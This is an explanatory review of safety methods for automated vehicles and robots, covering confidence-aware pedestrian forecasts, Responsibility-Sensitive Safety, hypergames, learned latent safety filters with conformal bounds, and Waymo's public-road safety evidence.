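| Sideways steps seen | Probability that $\beta=2$ | Next step: towards goal | Sideways | Away |
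|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 26% | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 39% | 31% | 30% |

The robot still can't determine where she is going, but its forecast is now spread almost evenly over the three directions, so it has to leave her more room. The spread also grows with each further step the robot predicts. Because no step has a probability of zero, the robot can recover from a wrong guess about her goal. Fisac and colleagues also gradually reduce the weight of old observations, so the forecast can narrow again when the person's behaviour fits the model.

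They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation in which a small quadcopter had to cross the same room. They compared the adaptive method with one fixed at high confidence ($\beta=10$) and one fixed at low confidence ($\beta=0.05$):

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods were similarly safe.
- When people walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal fastest. Both fixed versions came closer to the person.
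- When people walked to a goal that the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

These results show that adapting can improve both safety and speed. However, the recorded people could not react to the robot, and the planning model limited the quadcopter to 0.25 m/s in each direction, far below driving speeds. The safety certificate can also understate the risk of a collision. The robot accepts a path if this risk is at most 1% at each moment, and treats the highest of these risks as the risk of the whole path. A path with ten moments of 0.9% risk would therefore pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

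Calculating the forecast takes time, especially for several people. Lu, Bui and colleagues speed it up by simulating 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026). Forecasting ten steps for one person took 8 milliseconds. This was 300 times as fast as ordinary Python code on a standard processor, but only about 29 times as fast as compiled code on the same processor. With five people in a room, their system still produced 11 forecasts a second.

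A real robot using these forecasts had near-misses with people. Lu and colleagues attribute the near-misses to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's behaviour. Their planner also penalised a position only if the probability of a collision there was at least 10%, a much looser limit than the 1% in the earlier work.

The main weakness for a car is that the forecast widens only after someone has done something unexpected. A child standing still at the kerb gives the car no evidence before running, and if the child runs out within the car's stopping distance, the forecast widens too late. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast from past errors, can provide a margin before anything unusual happens.

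### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car can avoid estimating other road users' intent by planning for the worst case, but someone still has to decide what the worst case includes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which bases the worst case on what a careful driver should be expected to allow for.

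No car can rule out being hit by others, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. This is close to legal safety, but it draws on the "duty of care" in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The RSS paper also aims to prove that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way of turning safety into conditions a car can check than a method of driving.

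One of these conditions is a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v\rho+\frac{a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the following car's speed, $v_b$ is the front car's speed, and $\rho$ is the following car's response time. During that time the following car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and it then brakes at a rate of at least $a$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_b$.

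Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s. The following car responds in 0.2 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 5 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the distance is

$$3+0.04+23.72-14.06\approx12.7\text{ metres}.$$

The formula for fail-safe planning gave a distance of 11.4 metres for the same speeds and brakes. The RSS distance is longer because it allows for the following car accelerating before it responds.

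*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS, which covers avoiding collisions along the lane. The researchers checked the proof in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems. They also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so they could test it in simulation. The proof gives good reason to trust the mathematics, but it doesn't show how hard real drivers brake.

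The required distance depends heavily on how hard the engineer assumes the front car can brake. If the assumed maximum is 5 m/s², the distance falls to 4.3 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it at a relative speed of about 5.3 m/s, even though the following car obeyed the formula exactly. The Mobileye paper leaves the choice of such values to discussion with regulators.

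### What counts as reasonably foreseeable?

In 2022, the international engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets a minimum list of these assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in various driving scenarios. The assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). A 2025 amendment adds more scenarios and road users.

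Developers still have to choose suitable values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives guidance on choosing them, updating them as a scenario unfolds and checking them. IEEE states that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Any limit that a safety proof assumes on other road users' behaviour excludes something physically possible. Depending on the values, this could be a driver going at twice the speed limit, a car coming the wrong way along a motorway or a cyclist swerving unusually sharply. An accident that begins this way does not contradict the proof, which covers only behaviour within the assumed limits.

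The argument for accepting such limits is that a car could hardly move without them, as in the earlier example of passing an oncoming vehicle. IEEE points out that human drivers also rely on assumptions about others, formed from daily experience.

But a car can also get stuck because of how it plans. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, considers a car trying to overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes, so within seconds its reachable set covers both lanes, and no single path past it is safe in every case. Traffic rules don't solve this because changing lanes is legal. Yet the slow vehicle can't block both lanes at once, so the car can choose its path after seeing which lane the vehicle takes.

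Da's planner therefore prepares a separate path for each possible future. The paths must be identical until the car has had time to tell the futures apart, and each must be safe in the future it was prepared for. In 100 simulated runs, this planner overtook the slow vehicle every time and averaged 9.9 m/s. A planner that required one path to be safe in every future never overtook it and averaged 5.0 m/s. Both planners used the same predictions, so the improvement did not come from more optimistic assumptions about other drivers.

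This method relies on the car continuing to observe its surroundings, and Da acknowledges that a car whose sensors fail would need a path that is safe in every future. In a difficult merging test, the method reduced the collision rate from 16% to 5%. Da attributes the remaining collisions to unrealistic or malicious movements by the simulated vehicles.

The argument against relying on other road users' good behaviour is that people often break the rules. Da writes that drivers turning left fail to give way often enough that an automated car must be prepared for it, though he does not give a rate. Even if only 1 driver in 1,000 exceeds an assumed limit, a car that meets 500 drivers a day will meet such a driver about every two days. Most of these encounters will be harmless, but a proof that excludes them does not cover the few that are dangerous.

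Dropping an assumption when a driver visibly breaks it is a reasonable compromise, provided the car still has time to react. The car needs to allow from the start for behaviour that gives no warning, at least where the consequences would be severe and doing so slows the car only a little. For example, it can check both ways before entering a junction in case another driver ignores a red light.

### Drivers who cannot see each other

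Another driver can follow the rules as she understands them and still cause a crash because she does not know the car is there. Game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others decide, usually assumes that all players know who is playing. A hypergame drops this assumption and gives each player their own version of the game.

Suppose a truck is turning left, with one car following it through the turn and another coming the other way. The truck hides the two drivers from each other. If they could see each other, the turning driver would wait. But her version of the game has no oncoming car, so her best choice is to follow the truck. In the oncoming driver's version, nobody is behind the truck, so the best choice is to keep going once the truck has cleared the lane. Both choices are sensible given what each driver can see, but together they lead to a crash.

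Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, use hypergames to find such situations before an automated car meets them. They distinguish three levels. At level 0, everyone sees everyone. At level 1, drivers ignore whatever they can't see. At level 2, one road user, such as the automated car, understands that the others have incomplete views. The risk from the blocked view is

$$\text{risk}=S(\text{actions if all see each other})-S(\text{actions given what each sees}),$$

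where $S$ is the smallest gap between the vehicles. If the cars would stay 8 metres apart with a clear view but collide without one, the risk is 8 metres.

One study applied its method to recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction. It also added simulated vehicles where they would block someone's view, then simulated what the drivers would do.

| | Recorded traffic only | With added vehicles |
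|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a blocked view | 1,534 | 105,914 |
| Simulated crashes | 2 | 80 |

In 69 of the 80 crashes, one driver had followed another vehicle through a left turn without being able to see the oncoming traffic. Kahn and colleagues call this "tagging on". Fifty-three of the crashes were head-on collisions, and most of the 80 had high impact speeds.

On average, 1.65 seconds passed between when the drivers could first see each other and the crash. Human drivers take about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond, which would leave at most 0.35 seconds for braking. Braking at 5 m/s² for that long would reduce a car's speed by less than 2 m/s. An automated car that responded in 0.2 seconds could slow by about 7 m/s, which would make many of these crashes less severe, though it might not prevent them.

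The study does not measure how often such crashes happen. The researchers chose where to add vehicles and assumed that drivers ignore whatever they cannot see, whereas many real drivers would wait. Adding vehicles did not make a blocked view more dangerous. About 0.08% of these scenes ended in a crash, compared with 0.13% in the recorded traffic, though the recorded traffic had only two crashes, too few for a reliable rate. The method does find a much larger number of dangerous situations to test. It also shows that a planner should not assume an oncoming driver will make room for a car she cannot see.

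### When road users respond to each other

A car that never expects others to make room can instead get stuck. Suppose four people walk towards a robot in a corridor 8 metres wide. They are side by side, 2 metres apart, and each could move sideways at 1 m/s. After one second, their reachable sets fill the width of the corridor. The robot finds no safe way through and stops, although the people would probably have stepped aside. Researchers call this the freezing or frozen robot problem.

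In experiments by Lu and colleagues, when several people were in the room, the forecasts of their movements covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers solved this by assuming that anyone standing still would not move fast. That assumption is risky near a road, where a child may stand still just before running. They also noticed that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, which their model did not account for.

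*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes this response in a safety check for cars. In its model, the other driver is either a leader, who acts first and expects the car to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the car. The car estimates the driver's role and $\beta$, its confidence in the model, from the driver's recent movements.

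The car then ignores movements to which the model assigns a very low probability and computes the states in which the remaining movements could force a collision. If the driver behaves like a follower, this unsafe set shrinks and the car can merge. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, confidence in the model falls and the set grows back towards its full worst-case size.

Tian and colleagues compared this with a check that always assumed the worst case. The table shows the rate at which the safety controller overrode the planner, averaged over 20 simulated interactions.

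| Other driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Motorway, worst case | Motorway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, does not respond | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions when the car used either check. Without the confidence estimate, the car relied completely on the model and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. When the researchers kept the estimate but assumed that drivers ignore the car, the safety controller intervened about as often as in the worst case. The car therefore needs both a model of how others respond and a way to detect when that model is wrong.

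The distracted driver in these tests held the controls constant throughout, which gave the car time to detect the distraction. A driver who cooperates until the last second and then looks at her phone would be a harder test. Zero collisions in 20 runs per setting is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Acting to find out what someone intends

Tian and colleagues' car learns about a driver by observing her, but it may learn little if nothing makes her reveal her intentions. Suppose the car is planning to merge in front of a driver in the next lane, and there is again a 10% chance that she will not yield. While the car stays in its own lane, she keeps her speed whether or not she would yield, so observing her leaves the probability at 10%.

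If the car signals and moves slightly towards the lane marking, a driver who would yield will probably slow down. With the same likelihoods as at the side road, the two possible results are:

- She slows down, which has a probability of 73%. The chance that she will not yield falls to $0.01/0.73$, or about 1.4%.
- She does not slow down, which has a probability of 27%. The chance that she will not yield rises to 33%.

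If the car merges only when this chance is below 5%, it will never merge if it just waits, but it can merge in 73% of cases after making the small movement. A planner can calculate this if it models how the driver will respond and accounts for what the car will learn. The movement is worth making partly for the information it provides, like moving out to see past a truck.

Acting on a prediction about another driver is acceptable only if the car can still escape when the driver does something else. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) point out that a car needs some freedom to nudge towards others to show what it intends. Safety checks that keep the car out of everywhere another car could go often prevent this. Their controller instead computes the states from which the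 other driver could force a collision however well the car responds, and restricts the car only near those states.

The method was tested on a full-scale car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it in a short distance. The car avoided a collision even when the other driver acted carelessly or tried to hit it. It was safer than a car that simply followed the planner. It was about as safe as a car that switched to a separate emergency controller, and it drove more smoothly. The experiments involved only two cars, so they do not show that a car would still have an escape route in dense traffic.

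A driver's response can also be ambiguous. If she does not slow down, she may be unwilling to yield or may not have noticed the car. Moving closer might persuade her to yield if she has seen the car, but would be dangerous if she has not. The car should therefore return to the middle of its lane in either case.

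## Can the safety check be learned from sensor data?

A car can check its distance from another vehicle because an engineer has defined that distance. Many dangers have no such definition. Nobody has a formula for when an open bag will spill, although anyone can see from a photograph that it has. A loosely tied load on the truck ahead is a similar problem on the road. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot learn its safety check from camera images, for failures that are hard to define by hand.

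### How a latent safety filter works

Their method is a latent safety filter. "Latent" refers to a compact state that a neural network computes from sensor data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, while the latent state may have only a few hundred. The filter has five steps:

1. An encoder turns the latest images into a latent state $z_t$.
2. A world model, which is a learned model of how observations change with the robot's actions, predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ that the proposed action would lead to.
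3. A classifier gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. It learns this from recorded images that people have labelled as safe or failed.
4. A value function $V(z)$ gives the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. It follows the same recursion as the safe set on a known road, except that the world model replaces the physics.
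5. If $V(\hat z_{t+1})$ is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value.

For example, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax keeps warming for a moment after the robot lifts the pan. The margin is now 0.3. If the robot lifts the pan at once, the margin will fall to 0.1 and then recover, so lifting has a value of 0.1. If it waits one step and then lifts the pan, the margin will still reach −0.1. With a threshold of 0, the filter makes the robot lift the pan now, although the wax is not yet too hot.

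A latent state has too many variables for a grid calculation, so researchers approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. The approximation has no formal guarantee, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They also found that an abrupt override can ruin the task. In one test, a filter stopped a robot arm from spilling a bag but also stopped it from picking the bag up. When they trained a filter to adjust actions slightly instead of replacing them, the real arm completed the task safely 80% of the time, up from 38%.

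### What the latent state may leave out

Using a safety filter on a learned latent state assumes that the state contains whatever safety depends on. In a POMDP, an engineer lists the possible states, so the agent can represent its uncertainty about which one it is in. A latent state is learned from training data, so it may leave out a quantity that the images don't show. The filter then can't account for uncertainty about that quantity.

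*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this premise with a real robot arm. In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. A filter that used both a colour and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter that used only the colour camera failed in 85% of its trials, because wax doesn't look much different just before it overheats.

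A simulated version showed how such a filter can go wrong. A vehicle had to leave a hot area before overheating, but the colour images showed the damage only after it had left. The vehicle learned to stop inside the hot area, where it overheated without any failure appearing in its images.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once.

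### Measuring the missing information

Kim and colleagues propose checking for such gaps before the robot goes into use. Let $Y$ be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and $X$ the observation. Their measure is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. A score of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1 means that it settles the matter.

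For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.22 and the thermal camera 0.80. The colour camera looked much better on ordinary accuracy, with 87% against the thermal camera's 97%, but accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If one image in ten shows overheated wax, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate but scores 0 on the measure used here. However, this measure estimates a lower limit, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing.

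It also doesn't show the problem with the rice, where the colour camera scored 0.96 because it could detect a spill once it had happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared predictions several steps ahead. When the two world models made different predictions about a future spill, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

In the wax experiment, it was enough to have the missing sensor during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. With this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it did so earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures because it still couldn't tell how hot the wax was.

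### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the world model and changed the threshold using conformal prediction. This statistical method sets a threshold from past errors so that a new error crosses it only with a chosen probability.

Suppose a robot has spilled rice nine times. Just before each spill, its world model gave these probabilities of spilling, in ascending order:

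$$0.04,\ 0.11,\ 0.30,\ 0.42,\ 0.55,\ 0.61,\ 0.70,\ 0.83,\ 0.90.$$

The designer wants the filter to let through at most 20% of the movements that would cause a spill. With $n$ recorded spills and a permitted rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest predicted probability among those spills, where $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$. Here $k$ is 2, so the filter blocks any movement with a predicted probability of 0.11 or more. The next movement that would cause a spill is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It gets through only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

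The bound holds even if the world model is very poor, but it requires the ten cases to be exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when they all come independently from the same conditions. If the robot starts pouring water or using a different bottle, the bound no longer applies.

Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills and a permitted rate of 12%. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour camera alone and 0.24 with touch. They then tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

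| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the permitted rate, but the colour-only filter did so by refusing 82% of harmless movements. The bound doesn't mean that 88% of the movements a filter allows are safe. Of the 16 pours the colour-only filter allowed, 7 (44%) spilled rice, compared with 7 of 37 (19%) for the filter with touch.

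The 12% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. Another set of 50 spills would give a different threshold, and about 1 set in 20 would give a threshold that lets through more than 20% of future spills.

A statistical guarantee also depends on which quantity the designer calibrates. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid. It calibrates how similar a state must be to that image to count as a failure, then applies the threshold to the learned value function, on the assumption that the function's errors are small. The guarantee therefore covers only the similarity measure, not the value function.

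### Adapting the threshold during operation

Conditions on a street change, so old calibration data soon become a poor guide. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability assumption and corrected the error rate as new data arrived. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used at step $t$. After each prediction, the update is

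$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a step size.

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the range at first covers 80% of past errors. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next range covers 84%. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four hits therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 1 in 5.

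With these settings, the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from the target by at most $17/T$, however the data are generated. After 1,000 steps, the difference is less than 2 percentage points. But the bound would allow a miss at every one of the first 21 steps, and it does not prevent misses from occurring at the most dangerous moments.

### When the world model is wrong

A value function learned inside a world model inherits the model's mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the adaptive method to make a filter more cautious when this happens. At each step, the robot compares the latent state it predicted with the one its encoder infers from the new images. From recent differences it computes a radius $q$ around the next prediction, and then uses the lowest value within that radius:

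$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

If the world model has been accurate, $q$ is small and the filter rarely interferes. A cap on $q$ stops the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

Cao and Bansal tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. They compared it with UNISafe, the filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). UNISafe runs several predictive networks and treats a situation as unsafe if their predictions differ. In the slippery area, the networks made similar but wrong predictions, so the car crashed. The new filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away from the obstacle.

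They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded attempts, some of which had originally failed, and each filter could interrupt them. When the world model received images that were 10 steps old (about two thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The new filter needed 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but fast enough for the arm.

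In a simulation, the same type of arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stopped the arm from finishing. With the new filter, the arm finished more often but had somewhat more failures.

The statistical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the settings for the tomato, the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 75%, the prediction error will exceed the radius on no more than 45% of steps, plus the same $17/T$. The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. The method also becomes more cautious only after it detects an error, like a forecast that widens only after a pedestrian has done something unexpected.

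### Checking a whole run when the dynamics are unknown

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, deal with an agent that sees its exact state but doesn't know how its actions will change it. They combine conformal prediction with reachable sets:

1. They train a model of the dynamics together with a policy, and reward the policy for staying where the model can show that it is safe.
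2. They record 1,000 runs and compare them with the model's predictions. This gives a margin of error for each future step, wide enough that a whole run stays within the margins with a probability of at least 90%.
3. For a new starting state, they predict the run and test whether any state within the margins is unsafe.
4. They repeat this test for 2,000 starting states.

If a share $p$ of the $N$ starting states passes, the probability that a run stays safe is at least

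$$\left(p-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Here $\alpha=0.1$ is the permitted error of the margins, and $\delta=0.05$ allows for testing only a sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 sampled states pass, the formula gives $0.970\times0.9\times0.95$, or about 83%. The remaining 17% is the part that the method cannot rule out, not a measured accident rate. A smaller $\alpha$ would raise the limit but widen the margins, so fewer starting states would pass. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold from every starting state, but conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average across starting states.

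Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated settings. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of five other learning methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of the other methods matched it on drones, but only because they had learned to hover almost in place. In the driving test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.7 metres of the centre of its lane. The method assumes that the state is fully visible, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem. This assumption fails on a street where parked vans block the car's view.

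### How many safe actions does a filter refuse?

A filter can meet any limit on missed dangers by refusing every action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much refusal of safe actions the latent state causes. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse them all to catch the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in these mixed cells. If 30 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must refuse at least 30% of safe actions to catch every unsafe one in the data.

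They simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block in a random place. The ball's position and speed came from its own sensors, but only the camera showed the block. They compared three latent states, each with a trained classifier and a conformal limit of 2% on the unsafe actions it accepted. The last column shows how often the ball reached a reachable goal when a planner controlled it.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
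|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had fewer wall contacts, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether.

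All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but the filter on the world model's latent state accepted 15.3% of those that involved the block. The latent state omitted the block, although it was plainly visible in the images. The filter still met its overall limit because walls caused most of the danger. A car's filter could likewise meet a 2% limit by recognising the common dangers, yet still accept many of the unsafe actions that involve children.

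These results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% limit does not strictly cover the actions a planner chooses. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but it can't detect anything completely hidden from the camera, such as a child behind a van.

### What a 2% limit means for one manoeuvre

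A fail-safe check proves that a particular manoeuvre avoids a collision if the check's assumptions hold. A conformal limit of 2% means that a filter will accept, on average, no more than 2 in 100 unsafe actions of the kind in its calibration data, but it can't show whether the filter will accept a particular unsafe action. If a car's planner proposed 1,000 such actions in a year, the filter could accept an average of 20 and still meet the limit.

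Lowering the limit takes a lot of data. Mootz and colleagues' theorem requires at least $1/\delta-1$ recorded unsafe actions, which is 49 for a limit of 2% and 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A robot can spill rice 50 times in a laboratory, but nobody can collect thousands of dangerous encounters with children on the road. Simulation could supply them, but the limit would then apply only to simulated encounters.

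The physical tests of these filters used robot arms handling wax, rice, bags and tomatoes, while the car tests were all simulated. A learned filter may be the only check available for a danger such as a bag spilling its contents. But engineers can already check for collisions by computing reachable sets, and the evidence does not yet justify replacing that check with a learned one.

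## What have testing and public roads shown?

No developer can stage thousands of dangerous encounters with children, but a fleet that drives far enough will have some on public roads. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo. Its software passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

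### Where the trial and error happens

A robotaxi generally doesn't learn while it carries passengers. It runs a fixed version of the software, which the developer retrains between releases. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, a driving model practises in a simulator, where its early mistakes hurt nobody, and another model, the Critic, grades it. In the outer loop, the Critic picks out poor driving from real trips. Engineers then train the driving model on better alternatives, test it in simulation and release it if it passes a safety review.

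The value of this practice depends on the simulated road users. The simplest ones replay recordings and can't react, so some collisions in Wang and Althoff's motorway tests may have been artefacts. Replay can also make a manoeuvre look safer than it is. For example, a recorded driver may have slowed down because the original car edged towards her lane. If a new version of the software never edges over, she will still slow down in the replay, and the merge will look easier than it would be on the road.

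Simulated road users with learned behavior react to the car, but they may misbehave less often than real ones. If 1 in 1,000 real drivers fails to give way at a junction and only 1 in 10,000 simulated drivers does, a million simulated crossings will contain 100 such drivers instead of 1,000. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes Waymo's cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado. It can help engineers find out whether the software copes with such a scene, but not how often the scene occurs or whether real people would behave like the simulated ones.

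After simulation, developers test the car on real streets with a safety driver, who takes over when the car gets into difficulty. Some of these takeovers happen because something blocks the car's view. Nyberg and colleagues note that Apple's 2023 report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) listed 11 such cases.

Driverless service spreads from city to city. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by late 2025 also served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). New software also goes out in stages, which limits how many cars a new fault affects.

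A small first stage of a release can easily miss a rare fault, though. In autumn 2025, one software fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks for Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had run the software for a week and a half, covering 300,000 miles, the chance of even one citation would have been about 22%. So a release to the whole fleet is still exploration by trial and error, since the developer finds out on public streets what the software does.

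### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of $r$ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than $r$, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with rate $r$ would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

$$e^{-rn}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{r}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

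*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for this calculation.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than 1.09, with no deaths | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| No worse than 1.09, with one death | 435 million | 4.2 years |
| Better than 1.09, if the true rate is 20% lower | about 5 billion | about 48 years |

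Even the count of deaths is open to argument. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but national death rates include every death, whoever caused it.

Each software change makes the problem worse. The miles an old version drove are evidence about the new version only if the new one is no more dangerous, which is what the developer wants to show. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. If nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper limit would still have been $3.00/18$ million, or 16.6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the human rate. Most of the software stays the same between versions, so discarding all earlier evidence would be too strict. But the school-bus fault appeared after more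 than 100 million miles of driving, and nothing in those miles had pointed to it.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so comparing a fleet's injury crash rate with that of human drivers takes fewer miles. The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, and covers 56.7 million driverless miles on city streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took the cars' crashes from Waymo's mandatory reports to NHTSA and the human rates from police records for the same areas. They adjusted the human rates for unreported crashes and for where in each city the cars drove. Compared with these adjusted rates, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

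Waymo later made similar claims for longer periods. In December 2025 it told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Neither report gives Waymo's method. An analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Those data don't depend on police records, but Waymo staff co-wrote the study.

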